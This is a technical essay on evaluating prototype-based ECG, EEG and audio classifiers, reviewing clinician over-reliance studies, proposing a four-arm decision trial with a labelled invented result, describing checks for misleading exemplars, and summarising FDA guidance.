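Six cardiologists in that 2026 study read ECGs first without help and then with the model's probability and diagnosis. Over 2,418 decisions, they corrected 317 wrong answers and changed 100 right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 64.6% to about 73.6%, still well below the model's own 82.9%. Exemplars might have persuaded them to accept more of the model's good advice, or to abandon more of their own right answers. The main audio classifiers haven't been tested in a decision trial.

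### When the advice is wrong

Over-reliance means following wrong advice. Explanations should ideally reduce it by giving people a reason to reject a bad prediction, but they often don't.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested image-based explanations with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each of three possible causes was. They also saw model predictions, some of which came from a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians saw explanations along with the predictions.

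| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The baseline was 73.0%. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the percentage points lost to the biased model, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped at all. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

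*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Examples did better in an experiment that Chen, Liao and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They asked 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to guess either a person's income bracket or their profession from a short profile. Each participant judged 16 profiles alone and then again with a model's predictions, six of which were wrong. Half the predictions came with the weights of individual features or words, and half with the two most similar training profiles, their true labels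 and the model's predictions for them.

| Help | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Prediction and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Prediction and two examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

People did better with examples than they or the model did alone. The researchers' detailed counts show that when the model was wrong about a new profile, participants' success depended heavily on whether the model had also been wrong about the examples, which may explain the improvement.

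| Model's predictions for the two examples | Wrong predictions for which participants still gave the right answer |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 |

The experiment was small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues treat its statistics as exploratory. But the pattern matters for ECG and EEG because an ordinary prototype display can't give this warning, as it shows the exemplar's label but usually omits the model's prediction for it. Developers could add that prediction, using a copy of the model trained without the exemplar because networks tend to do well on recordings they were trained on. ProtoPMed-EEG's full interface shows the network's prediction and the experts' votes for each exemplar, but the simpler screen in the user study didn't.

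In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024) compared exemplars with highlighted regions as explanations for advice on chest X-rays. Physicians trusted the advice more when it came with highlighted regions, whether or not it was correct. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians each read eight cases with advice from a simulated assistant. All the advice came with one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether exemplars are better than no explanation. High-confidence advice also came with more classic exemplars, as the researchers had intended (Healthcare in Europe, *Too much trust in AI?*), but a real prototype network doesn't guarantee this.

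The most worrying evidence comes from a system that cites documents. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the physicians' judgments about the sources were associated with very different responses to right and wrong advice.

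| Physician's response | Judged at least one source supportive | Judged no source supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with correct advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

A cardiologist who accepts a match between two ECGs is much like a physician who accepts a source. But the comparison is limited because Chanda and colleagues didn't randomize which sources would look supportive, and physicians who already doubted their own answers may have judged the sources more generously. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions.

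### A trial with four arms

A better ECG trial would need four conditions, or arms, to separate the effects of the prediction, seeing any example, and seeing the particular example the network chose.

| Arm | What the cardiologist sees | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The new ECG | Unaided accuracy |
| Prediction only | The ECG, the predicted label and its probability | The effect of the prediction, compared with no help |
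| Random exemplar | The same, plus a random training ECG with the predicted label | The effect of seeing any example, compared with the prediction only |
| Network's exemplar | The same, plus the training ECG that the network cites | The effect of the network's choice, compared with a random exemplar |

The random exemplar must have the predicted label, not the true one. Otherwise, whenever the prediction was wrong, the exemplar would reveal the right answer. Both exemplar arms should use the same layout and leave out similarity scores, so that cardiologists can't tell which kind of exemplar they are seeing.

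Earlier experiments include most of the elements needed for such a test. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, each intensive care doctor worked in four arms, including advice with and without an explanation, and saw different patients in each. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly replaced real explanations with shuffled ones in ten cases. Showing a random exemplar is a milder version of the same test, because the exemplar is still a real example of its label. Participants should consent in advance to seeing some altered explanations.

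Suppose the trial uses 200 ECGs, of which the classifier gets 140 right and 60 wrong. The organisers divide them into four sets of 50, each with 15 wrong predictions. Every cardiologist reads each set in a different arm, and the pairing of sets and arms rotates from one cardiologist to the next. Nobody reads the same ECG twice, so cardiologists can't be influenced by remembering an ECG from an earlier arm, and each ECG appears equally often in every arm.

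The wrong predictions should be mistakes the network actually made. If the organisers invented them, they would have to invent the exemplars too, and the trial wouldn't show how convincing the network's real mistakes look. Leaving out wrong predictions would hide over-reliance, a limitation that *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges in its own design. Including a higher proportion of wrong predictions than the network normally makes would make over-reliance easier to measure, but the organisers would then have to recalculate overall accuracy for the network's normal error rate.

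The true diagnoses should come from evidence beyond the ECG where possible, such as a scan that confirms an infarction. The trial can then include ambiguous ECGs that a panel of readers might disagree about. For EEG patterns defined by expert opinion, the organisers could report results separately for clear and disputed samples.

The number of cardiologists needed depends largely on how many decisions about wrong predictions the trial requires. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful acceptance from 40% to 50%, each arm needs about 385 such decisions. With 15 per cardiologist, that means at least 26 cardiologists. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same person, or about the same ECG, tend to be alike.

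### An invented result

Suppose 40 cardiologists complete the trial, and they decide only whether each ECG shows a bundle branch block. Each arm then has 2,000 decisions, 1,400 with a correct prediction and 600 with a wrong one. Because the answer is yes or no, a cardiologist who rejects a wrong prediction always gives the right answer.

| Arm | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Overall accuracy |
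|---|---|---|---|
| No help | not applicable | not applicable | 70.0% |
| Prediction only | 1,120 (80%) | 240 (40%) | 74.0% |
| Random exemplar | 1,274 (91%) | 348 (58%) | 76.3% |
| Network's exemplar | 1,288 (92%) | 360 (60%) | 76.4% |

Showing the network's exemplars raised the cardiologists' overall accuracy by 2.4 points compared with showing predictions alone, but only because they accepted more predictions, both correct and wrong, and most predictions were correct. They became worse at telling the two apart, as the gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions shrank from 40 points to 32. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide this decline.

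The benefit therefore depends on how often the network is right:

accuracy = a × C + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

Here a is the share of predictions that are correct, C is the share of correct predictions that people accept, and W is the share of wrong predictions that they accept. If the acceptance rates stay the same and the network is right 90% of the time, the exemplars raise the accuracy of people's decisions from 78.0% to 86.8%. If the network is right only 60% of the time, they lower it from 72.0% to 71.2%. The exemplars break even when the network is right 62.5% of the time. The network's accuracy could fall below that level at a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those in the training data, even with the same exemplars.

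Exemplars that helped cardiologists judge the advice would lead them to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. If they accepted 85% of correct predictions and 20% of wrong ones, their accuracy in this trial would be 83.5%, compared with 70% if they accepted every prediction.

In the invented result, the network's exemplars also led to only two more correct decisions out of 2,000 than random exemplars did. The hospital could get nearly the same accuracy by showing one textbook ECG for each label, which a cardiologist could check in advance. This would not solve the problem of extra wrongful acceptances, because the random exemplars produced nearly as many.

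## Finding exemplars that look right but mislead

A clinician who finds an exemplar convincing may also accept the label beside it, even when the label is wrong. Reviewers therefore have to look for faults that an expert can't see by comparing two traces. It makes sense to start with checks that need only an expert and a list of exemplars, and leave checks that need edited recordings until last.

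### A mislabelled exemplar

Projection uses the training labels without checking them. If someone entered "normal" for an ECG that shows right bundle branch block, that ECG can become the exemplar of a "normal" prototype. Later patients with the same block will match it well, and each match will raise the score for "normal". The two traces look alike, so comparing them does not reveal the labeling error.

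A cardiologist can reveal a labelling error by reading the exemplar without its label and naming a different diagnosis. To decide which exemplars to reread first, developers can look up each one's nearest training recordings in the embedding. If an exemplar is labelled "normal" but 17 of its 20 nearest recordings are labelled "right bundle branch block", its label is suspect. This lookup won't catch an error that one hospital made consistently, because the neighbours would share it.

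If developers hide a mislabelled exemplar from users, or leave it out of the ratings as Sethi and colleagues did, its vector stays in the calculation. To remove it, they have to correct the label, repeat the projection and refit the final weights. They then need to review the recording that replaces it.

Experts disagree about EEGs so often that one dissenting reader is weak evidence that an exemplar's label is wrong. Showing the experts' vote count beside the exemplar is more honest than forcing a yes or no answer.

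### A match on noise, device or site

Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment shows how badly a match can mislead. They start from the condition that a network should score two image patches as similar exactly when the patches look similar to a person. In the experiment, they compressed the training photographs of only half the species and measured each network's accuracy on test photographs compressed the same way and on the originals. They then tried a repair, giving every training photograph a 50% chance of compression, whatever its species.

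| Encoder | Compressed as in training | Originals | Compressed, after repair | Originals, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The same encoders scored between 76% and 80% when Hoffmann and colleagues trained them on ordinary photographs. The shortcut therefore slightly raised the networks' test accuracy, as long as the test photographs had the same flaw as the training ones. The repair restored most of the accuracy on the originals and made the similarity scores less erratic, but it didn't fully solve the problem.

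A second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues broke the condition in the other direction. They added noise too faint for people to see and made a network match a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. The noise moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of photographs with one encoder and 93.0% with another. Training the networks to resist such noise cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Such noise has to be designed, so the compression result is more relevant to hospitals, where recordings come from different machines. But deliberate interference is also possible, and Baniecki and Biecek showed that prototypes can be altered to give misleading explanations.

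Classifiers can take similar shortcuts with ECG data. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) examined embeddings from the foundation model ECGFounder for 8,888 ECGs from PTB-XL, the collection that Sethi and colleagues also used. The embeddings predicted which of two machines had recorded each ECG (AUROC 0.959) better than age, sex and the diagnostic label did (0.750, or 0.839 with the recording year added). The odds of the diagnosis under study were 11 to 12 times higher on one machine than on the other, so a network could gain accuracy by recognising the machine.

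*PhysioTRACE* attributes the signal to the combination of machine, period and hospital workflow, not to the hardware alone. The result shows that an encoder can carry this information, but not that any prototype network uses it.

Before altering any waveforms, reviewers can look for the problem in the records by counting how often the exemplar comes from the same machine as the new ECG, and comparing this with the rate for random training ECGs with the same label. If the figures were 80% and 55%, the machine would probably be affecting the match. To test this directly, reviewers can apply another machine's filter settings to the new ECG, or add mains hum, and recalculate the score.

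Language models can help with the search. In *Mixed Signals* (2026), three language models examined ECG classifiers that had learned shortcuts from mains hum, a calibration pulse or a muscle filter. Opus and GLM identified all three shortcuts without a hint, while DeepSeek missed the filter. None reported a false cause in a control case where nothing was wrong. The language models then switched off the shortcuts inside the network.

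Replacing a noisy exemplar with a clean one removes the visible sign of the problem but doesn't change the encoder. It is better to vary the filters and noise across all diagnoses during training, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with compression, and then repeat the test on recordings from a machine that the training data didn't include.

### A highlight in the wrong place

ProtoPNet draws a highlight by enlarging its map of similarity scores, which assumes that each position in the map corresponds to the same position in the recording. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) disproves this assumption with a two-layer network and a nine-pixel image. Only the top-left pixel is bright, but each layer passes its value down and to the right, so the value ends up in the bottom-right corner of the map and the enlarged map highlights an empty corner of the image. The example doesn't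 show how often the method fails in trained networks.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the problem on bird photographs. They changed only the pixels outside the highlighted box, in the way that would lower the similarity score the most. The score would have stayed the same if the box had contained everything that affected it.

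| Network | Average fall in score | Fall after repair | Accuracy | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

These are worst cases, and ordinary noise outside the box would have a smaller effect. The repair changes training by hiding random rectangles of each photograph and by penalising the network if the similarity map changes when everything outside the highlight is removed. The penalty adds about 40% to the training time. Hiding rectangles adds almost no time, and on its own it reduced ProtoPNet's fall from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%.

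Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet resists these changes because it scores matches by projecting each embedding onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. Many ECG and audio models use cosine similarity, which is close to this projection, so they may resist the changes too, but the evidence comes from photographs.

A bad highlight can also make a good match look wrong. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, hid up to 2% of each photograph, starting with the most strongly highlighted pixels. ProtoTree's prototypes kept an average of 98% of their similarity score, so those pixels had little effect on it. The prototypes kept only 77% when the researchers chose the pixels with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the score back through the network's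 layers.

With the original highlights, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background instead of a bird, but with PRP only one (0.5%) did. A cardiologist who sees a highlight on a flat stretch of ECG should therefore have its location checked before rejecting the exemplar.

More precise highlights don't always make sense to people, though. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that PRP highlighted a duck's beak when the prototype showed the back of its head. Wolf and colleagues proposed a different fix, based on Shapley values. A pixel's Shapley value is how much adding it to a group of other pixels changes the score, averaged over all possible groups. These values add up to the total change in the score, unlike those in enlarged maps. On a standard test that removes pixels in order of importance, the Shapley values did more than 1,000 times better than ProtoPNet's maps.

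Calculating Shapley values requires a replacement for the missing pixels, which is hard to choose for an ECG. Replacing a raised ST segment with zero volts removes the sign of infarction. But a normal ST segment is already close to zero, so replacing it changes almost nothing, and the segment would get little credit for a prediction of "normal".

For an ECG classifier already in use, the simplest check is to alter only the trace outside the highlighted window and see whether the score changes. If it does, the display should show the wider stretch of the trace that affects the score. Developers of a new classifier can avoid the problem by encoding each window separately, as ProtoSSL does.

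### One prototype does most of the work

A classifier may rely on only one of a class's five prototypes. Once one prototype is close to most of the class's training recordings, the clustering loss does little to improve the others. The speech classifier that Negroni and colleagues trained had a dominant prototype in most classes.

Prototypes can also duplicate each other. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed its neck. Conversely, a single prototype can cover several different features. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes one that combined throats and heads of different colours. On an ECG, such a prototype might respond to both raised ST segments and tall T waves, while its exemplar showed only one of them. Looking at the five closest matches to each prototype usually reveals this problem, because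 the matches won't share a feature.

To find a dominant prototype, developers can record which prototype contributes most to each prediction. The contribution should be the prototype's weight multiplied by its score minus its average score over all recordings. Otherwise, a prototype that scores highly on every recording will seem important even though it doesn't help tell the classes apart.

Suppose five infarction prototypes lead in 460, 25, 10, 5 and 0 of 500 predictions. Their shares are 0.92, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and the effective number of prototypes is

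1 / (0.92² + 0.05² + 0.02² + 0.01² + 0²) = 1.18

Users will nearly always see the same exemplar, even if cardiologists have approved five good ones. If that exemplar shows an anterior infarction, it will be a poor match for patients with an inferior infarction.

A prototype that is rarely the largest contributor to a prediction may still represent a rare form of the condition or add a little to many predictions. Before deleting one, developers should set its weights to zero and check the accuracy for each form separately. If accuracy doesn't change, they can remove the prototype and refit the weights. If no prototype represents a particular form, they need more training recordings of that form.

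### The exemplar on screen didn't decide the class

Most displays show the exemplars with the highest similarity scores, but these may not be enough to determine the classifier's prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented classifier for two kinds of penguin.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, first bird | Score, second bird |
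|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Both birds get 115 points for royal, but the first gets 47 for emperor and the second gets 137. A display of the best match would show the royal beak, with a score of 8, for both birds, although the classifier labels the second one an emperor.

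Soria and colleagues then calculated how many prototypes a display would need to guarantee the predicted class. Their method lists prototypes from the highest score down until the class would stay the same whatever scores the remaining prototypes had, between zero and the lowest score listed. For ProtoPNets that started with ten prototypes per class, the list averaged 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 78 for pets and 239 for birds. The ten strongest prototypes were usually too few on every dataset except the digits.

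This standard is strict because it allows for combinations of scores that no real photograph would produce, so the figure of 239 prototypes per bird does not show that all of them had a noticeable effect. A long list may still be a useful warning that a prediction is wrong. For cars, correct predictions needed 12 prototypes on average and wrong ones needed 141.

The first version of the method had further options that worked only with distances. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended these to cosine similarity, which matters for ECG and audio models. One known score limits the others. If a recording has a cosine of a with one prototype, and that prototype has a cosine of b with another, the recording's cosine with the other prototype lies between

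ab − √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²) and ab + √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²)

With a at 0.95 and b at 0.60, the range is 0.32 to 0.82, so even an excellent match with the exemplar on screen leaves a lot of doubt about the one that isn't shown.

More simply, a reviewer can subtract each prototype's weight for the runner-up from its weight for the predicted class, then multiply the difference by the prototype's score to get its contribution to the lead. For the first penguin, the royal beak adds 80 points and the crest adds 30, while the emperor beak subtracts 10, the neck patch 30 and the back 2, which leaves a lead of 68. A doctor would learn more from exemplars chosen by these contributions, including the largest one against the prediction, than from those chosen by highest raw score.

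### Erasing the feature that should matter

The checks so far can show that an exemplar affected the result, but not which of its features mattered. To find out, a reviewer has to change one feature of the new recording while keeping the exemplar the same.

Suppose a classifier labels an ECG as an anterior infarction and gives it a similarity of 9.0 to an exemplar with raised ST segments. Normal ECGs score 3.5 on average against the same prototype. A reviewer lowers the ST segment in the highlighted window to the baseline and blends the edges to avoid an artificial step. She then starts again from the original ECG and makes the same change in every beat. As a control, she shifts an equally long stretch between two beats by the same voltage.

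Finally, she adds baseline wander, a slow drift that breathing or movement can cause. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) ran such tests at signal-to-noise ratios of 24, 18, 12 and 6 decibels. At 12 decibels, the drift has about one-sixteenth of the signal's power. That study's heartbeat classifier kept its accuracy under random noise at this level, and drift affected it less than random noise did, so 12 decibels is a reasonable choice.

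The table gives invented scores for three classifiers.

| Change to the new ECG | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| ST elevation erased in the highlighted window | 4.1 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| ST elevation erased in every beat | 3.8 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Same shift between beats | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Baseline wander at 12 decibels | 8.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

For classifier A, erasing the ST elevation in the window removes 4.9 of the 5.5 points that separate this match from an average normal ECG. The control and the drift have little effect. So the match depends mainly on the feature a cardiologist would point to, in the place where the software highlights it.

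Classifier B's match would look just as good to a cardiologist as classifier A's, but B's score hardly changes without the ST elevation and drops sharply when the baseline drifts. Drift also tilts the ST segments, so it could legitimately lower the score of a classifier that measures them. That can't explain the drop here, because erasing the elevation made almost no difference. The two ECGs may have matched because the same machine's filter gave both an unusually flat baseline, so the reviewer should test the filter settings next.

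Classifier C uses ST elevation, but from beats outside the highlighted window. The diagnosis has a sensible basis, and the highlight is wrong.

If a classifier's score stays high after ST elevation is removed, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut, or it may be matching deep Q waves or inverted T waves. A match on those would be medically reasonable, because infarctions can cause them too. The reviewer should erase each of these features in turn before drawing a conclusion. She should also repeat the test on several dozen ECGs, because one patient's result may be unusual, and check whether adding ST elevation to normal ECGs raises their scores.

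### The same test on sound

For sound, the reviewer needs recordings in which people have marked when each event starts and stops. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) used such recordings to test explanations of ordinary audio classifiers. They divided each clip into 100-millisecond steps and made about 3,000 altered copies, replacing 20% to 40% of the clip with silence or noise. A second model then learned which replaced steps changed the classifier's output.

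When the task was to detect the word "little", the important steps coincided almost perfectly with the word. Bolaños and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding coughs to all the happy clips in a collection of emotional speech. This raised the AUROC for "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943, and they used the same method to expose the cough. A reviewer going by test scores would have preferred this classifier to the one trained without the added coughs.

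For a prototype network, the reviewer can measure the similarity score directly. For example, a clip with a 0.7-second bird call might have a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a prototype. She replaces the call with background from elsewhere in the clip, then, in a fresh copy, does the same to 0.7 seconds without a call. If the score falls to 0.35 without the call but is 0.80 after the second replacement, the match depends on the call. Scores of 0.79 and 0.41 would mean that it depends on something in the background, even if the exemplar contains a perfect example of the call.

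The choice of replacement matters. Bolaños and colleagues got better results with noise for drum sounds and with silence for AudioSet clips. A sudden silence can also act as a new cue, so both are worth trying.

Their results show the risk of relying on a single deletion score. On the drum recordings, one method ranked best when they measured how far the classifier's output fell after deleting the steps it rated most important, but worst when they compared those steps with the marked times. The marked times are also an imperfect standard, because they show where the event is, not what the classifier used. They are most useful to a reviewer for deciding what to cut.

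### What "faithful by design" covers

Only some of the steps between the recording and the explanation in a prototype network are faithful or interpretable by design, although developers often describe the whole network that way.

| Step | Does the design guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| The similarity scores produce the class score | Yes, and anyone with the weights can recalculate it |
| The exemplar's embedding is the prototype | Yes after projection, but not if the software only shows similar clips |
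| The exemplars on screen settle the class | No, unless the display includes enough of them |
| The highlighted window produced the match | No, unless the network encodes each window separately |
| Similar embeddings mean similar waveforms | No |
| The feature an expert notices produced the match | No |

Wolf and colleagues accept that the final sum is faithful to the distances between embeddings, but only if developers drop ProtoPNet's logarithm. The logarithm seems a smaller problem than the misplaced highlights because, although it makes distances a poor guide to a prototype's influence, the scores still add up exactly.

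Xu-Darme and colleagues go further and argue that these networks are not really explainable by design, because a decision based on distances between embeddings doesn't have to make sense to a person. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, also treats predicting with prototypes and making them interpretable as separate design choices.

The design still has an advantage over a conventional network with a saliency map. It scores the resemblance to each exemplar separately, so a reviewer can erase the ST elevation and see how that score changes. For ECG 3908, this test would show how much the match with prototype 80 depended on ST elevation.

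## Deciding whether a system is fit for use

An approver can judge a prototype classifier's fitness only for a particular job. The same share of unconvincing exemplars might be tolerable in a factory and dangerous in intensive care, so it makes sense to work out the consequences of each kind of mistake before setting pass marks.

### Two ways an exemplar can do harm

A user may dismiss a correct prediction because the cited example looks implausible, or accept a wrong one because the example looks plausible. The cases below are invented.

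| System | Correct prediction dismissed | Wrong prediction accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure monitor | The alarm is right, but the exemplar is full of muscle noise. The nurse silences the alarm and the seizure continues. | The network mistakes chewing for a seizure and shows a real seizure as its exemplar. The patient gets sedating drugs for nothing. |
| Chest-pain ECG | The network detects an infarction but cites one in another part of the heart. The doctor doubts it, and treatment starts late. | The network calls an early infarction "normal" and shows a similar normal ECG. The patient goes home. |
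| Factory sound monitor | The exemplar comes from a different machine. The engineer ignores a failing bearing, and it breaks. | The engineer stops the line to replace a healthy bearing. |
| Forensic voice analysis | The analyst doubts a correct "synthetic" label, and a faked confession reaches court. | The analyst accepts a wrong "synthetic" label, and the court never hears a genuine recording. |

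How much damage a mistake does depends largely on whether anything later would catch it. A repeat ECG and blood tests can reveal a missed infarction, but a convincing example of a normal ECG gives a busy doctor a reason not to order them. In a factory, the losses are mostly financial, unless the machine can injure someone. Later events may never expose a forensic analyst's error, so it matters that the analyst usually has time to use a second method.

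The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how people who rely too much on software can follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Both errors are more likely when people have to act quickly. A nurse who silences a correct alarm makes neither error, since she received a prompt and rejected it. An approver who checks only for over-reliance would therefore miss cases where implausible examples lead staff to reject correct output.

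Showing exemplars can reduce one of the two harms while increasing the other. In the invented ECG trial described earlier, the network was right 70% of the time. For every 100 predictions, adding its exemplars prevented 8.4 dismissals of correct predictions but caused 6 more acceptances of wrong ones. The exemplars would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong prediction was more than 1.4 times as bad as dismissing a correct one (8.4 / 6).

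### What to ask for before release

Two experts should independently review every exemplar the software can show, and a third should settle disagreements. The approver needs the result for each exemplar as well as the average. At two minutes each, ProtoPMed-EEG's 45 exemplars would take a reviewer an hour and a half.

ProtoEEG-kNN can cite any of its 12,411 training EEGs, so one reviewer would need about 103 hours to check them all, even at 30 seconds each. Developers could instead restrict the search to a reviewed subset and measure the accuracy again. Hiding the unreviewed EEGs from the display isn't enough, because they would still affect the predictions.

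The approver also needs separate results for correct predictions, wrong predictions and ambiguous recordings. For wrong predictions, the important figure is how often experts accept the match. The developers should provide the worst cases, which are the wrong predictions whose matches every reviewer accepted. An approver will probably learn more from reading a dozen of these than from the percentage.

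Ambiguous recordings have no agreed label to score the classifier against. Developers can still report whether the classifier's probabilities follow the split in expert opinion, and whether the display includes an example from each of the most likely classes.

The remaining evidence should come from tests that erase diagnostic features and from a trial of people's decisions. The approver should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, because it is easy to excuse a near miss afterwards, such as 78% against a pass mark of 80%.

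### How many ratings are enough

Suppose the developers expect experts to accept about 85% of matches and want to estimate the figure to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If every rating is independent, the number they need is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² = 196

Here p is the expected acceptance rate and d is the margin of error. A result of 85% would mean the true rate is probably between 80% and 90%. An approver who wants good evidence that the true rate is at least 85% would need a result of about 90% in a sample of this size.

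Asking 14 experts about the same 14 matches also produces 196 ratings, but they contain much less information. If one match is obviously poor, most of the experts will reject it, and the later rejections add little to the first. The usual correction divides the number of ratings by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of ratings per match and ρ is the correlation between two experts' ratings of the same match. For yes-or-no ratings, ρ is roughly the same as kappa, which was 0.29 among the students who judged ECG exemplars for Song and colleagues. The table uses 0.3.

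| Matches | Ratings per match | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 1 | 196 | 196 | 5.0 points |
| 28 | 7 | 196 | 70 | 8.4 points |
| 14 | 14 | 196 | 40 | 11.1 points |
| 79 | 7 | 553 | 198 | 5.0 points |
| 128 | 2 | 256 | 197 | 5.0 points |

Adding experts can't make up for having too few matches. With 14 matches, even an unlimited number of experts would provide the equivalent of only 47 independent ratings (14 / 0.3).

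The best choice in the table is probably 128 matches with two ratings each. The first row needs fewer ratings but doesn't measure agreement between reviewers. The developers should share the work among several experts, because one strict reviewer could otherwise shift the whole result. With eight reviewers, each would rate 32 matches. The matches should also include many different exemplars, because ratings of the same exemplar tend to be similar, even when it is compared with different patients' recordings.

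Wrong predictions need a separate sample. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time must process about 1,000 recordings to produce 100 errors, but the experts need to rate only those 100.

### Replacing an exemplar

The release plan should state when an exemplar will be removed, such as when two experts confirm a labelling error or when a match turns out to depend on mains hum. Replacing an exemplar changes the classifier, so the developers should treat the result as a new version and test it again.

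Overall accuracy can hide the harm done by a replacement. Suppose a replacement changes 26 of 2,000 test predictions, correcting 14 and introducing 12 errors. Accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points, but if 10 of the 12 new errors are inferior infarctions, the prototypes no longer cover that condition well. Developers should therefore list every prediction that changed and have an expert look for a pattern. They should also keep some test recordings in reserve, because over many replacements they will tend to favour versions that happen to suit the usual test set.

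In the US, manufacturers can ask the FDA to authorise specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans. A fixed procedure for replacing exemplars seems suited to such a plan, though the manufacturer would have to convince the agency.

### New sites and new machines

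Approval at one hospital is weak evidence that a system is fit for use at another. ProtoPMed-EEG did worse at a second hospital, and nobody tested whether its exemplars helped people there.

A new site should first run the classifier without showing staff its output. Local experts can then compare its accuracy, similarity scores and matched examples with the original results, separately for each model of machine. They should repeat this check after any update that changes a machine's filters.

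Finding no seriously misleading matches in a small local sample can be falsely reassuring. If experts check 60 matches from a new machine and find none, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. Dividing 3 by the number checked gives this rough upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 matches with none seriously misleading.

The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with the agency's Canadian and British counterparts, recommends telling users how to carry out this kind of local testing, what the known failure modes are, and which patient groups the data represent poorly. For a prototype classifier, this information should include any form of a condition that has no exemplar.

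### What US rules ask for

Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms or a written report.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
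4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

FDA guidance counts ECG waveforms and QRS complexes as patterns, so a classifier that analyzes them for a medical purpose is a device, however good its explanations are. The guidance defines signals to include measurements from sensors attached to the body, which should cover scalp electrodes, although it doesn't name EEG. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough is also a device.

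Software that works from written ECG reports rather than the signal can still count as a device. In one of the agency's examples, software uses reported ST elevation and blood test results to identify possible heart attacks. It counts as a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision.

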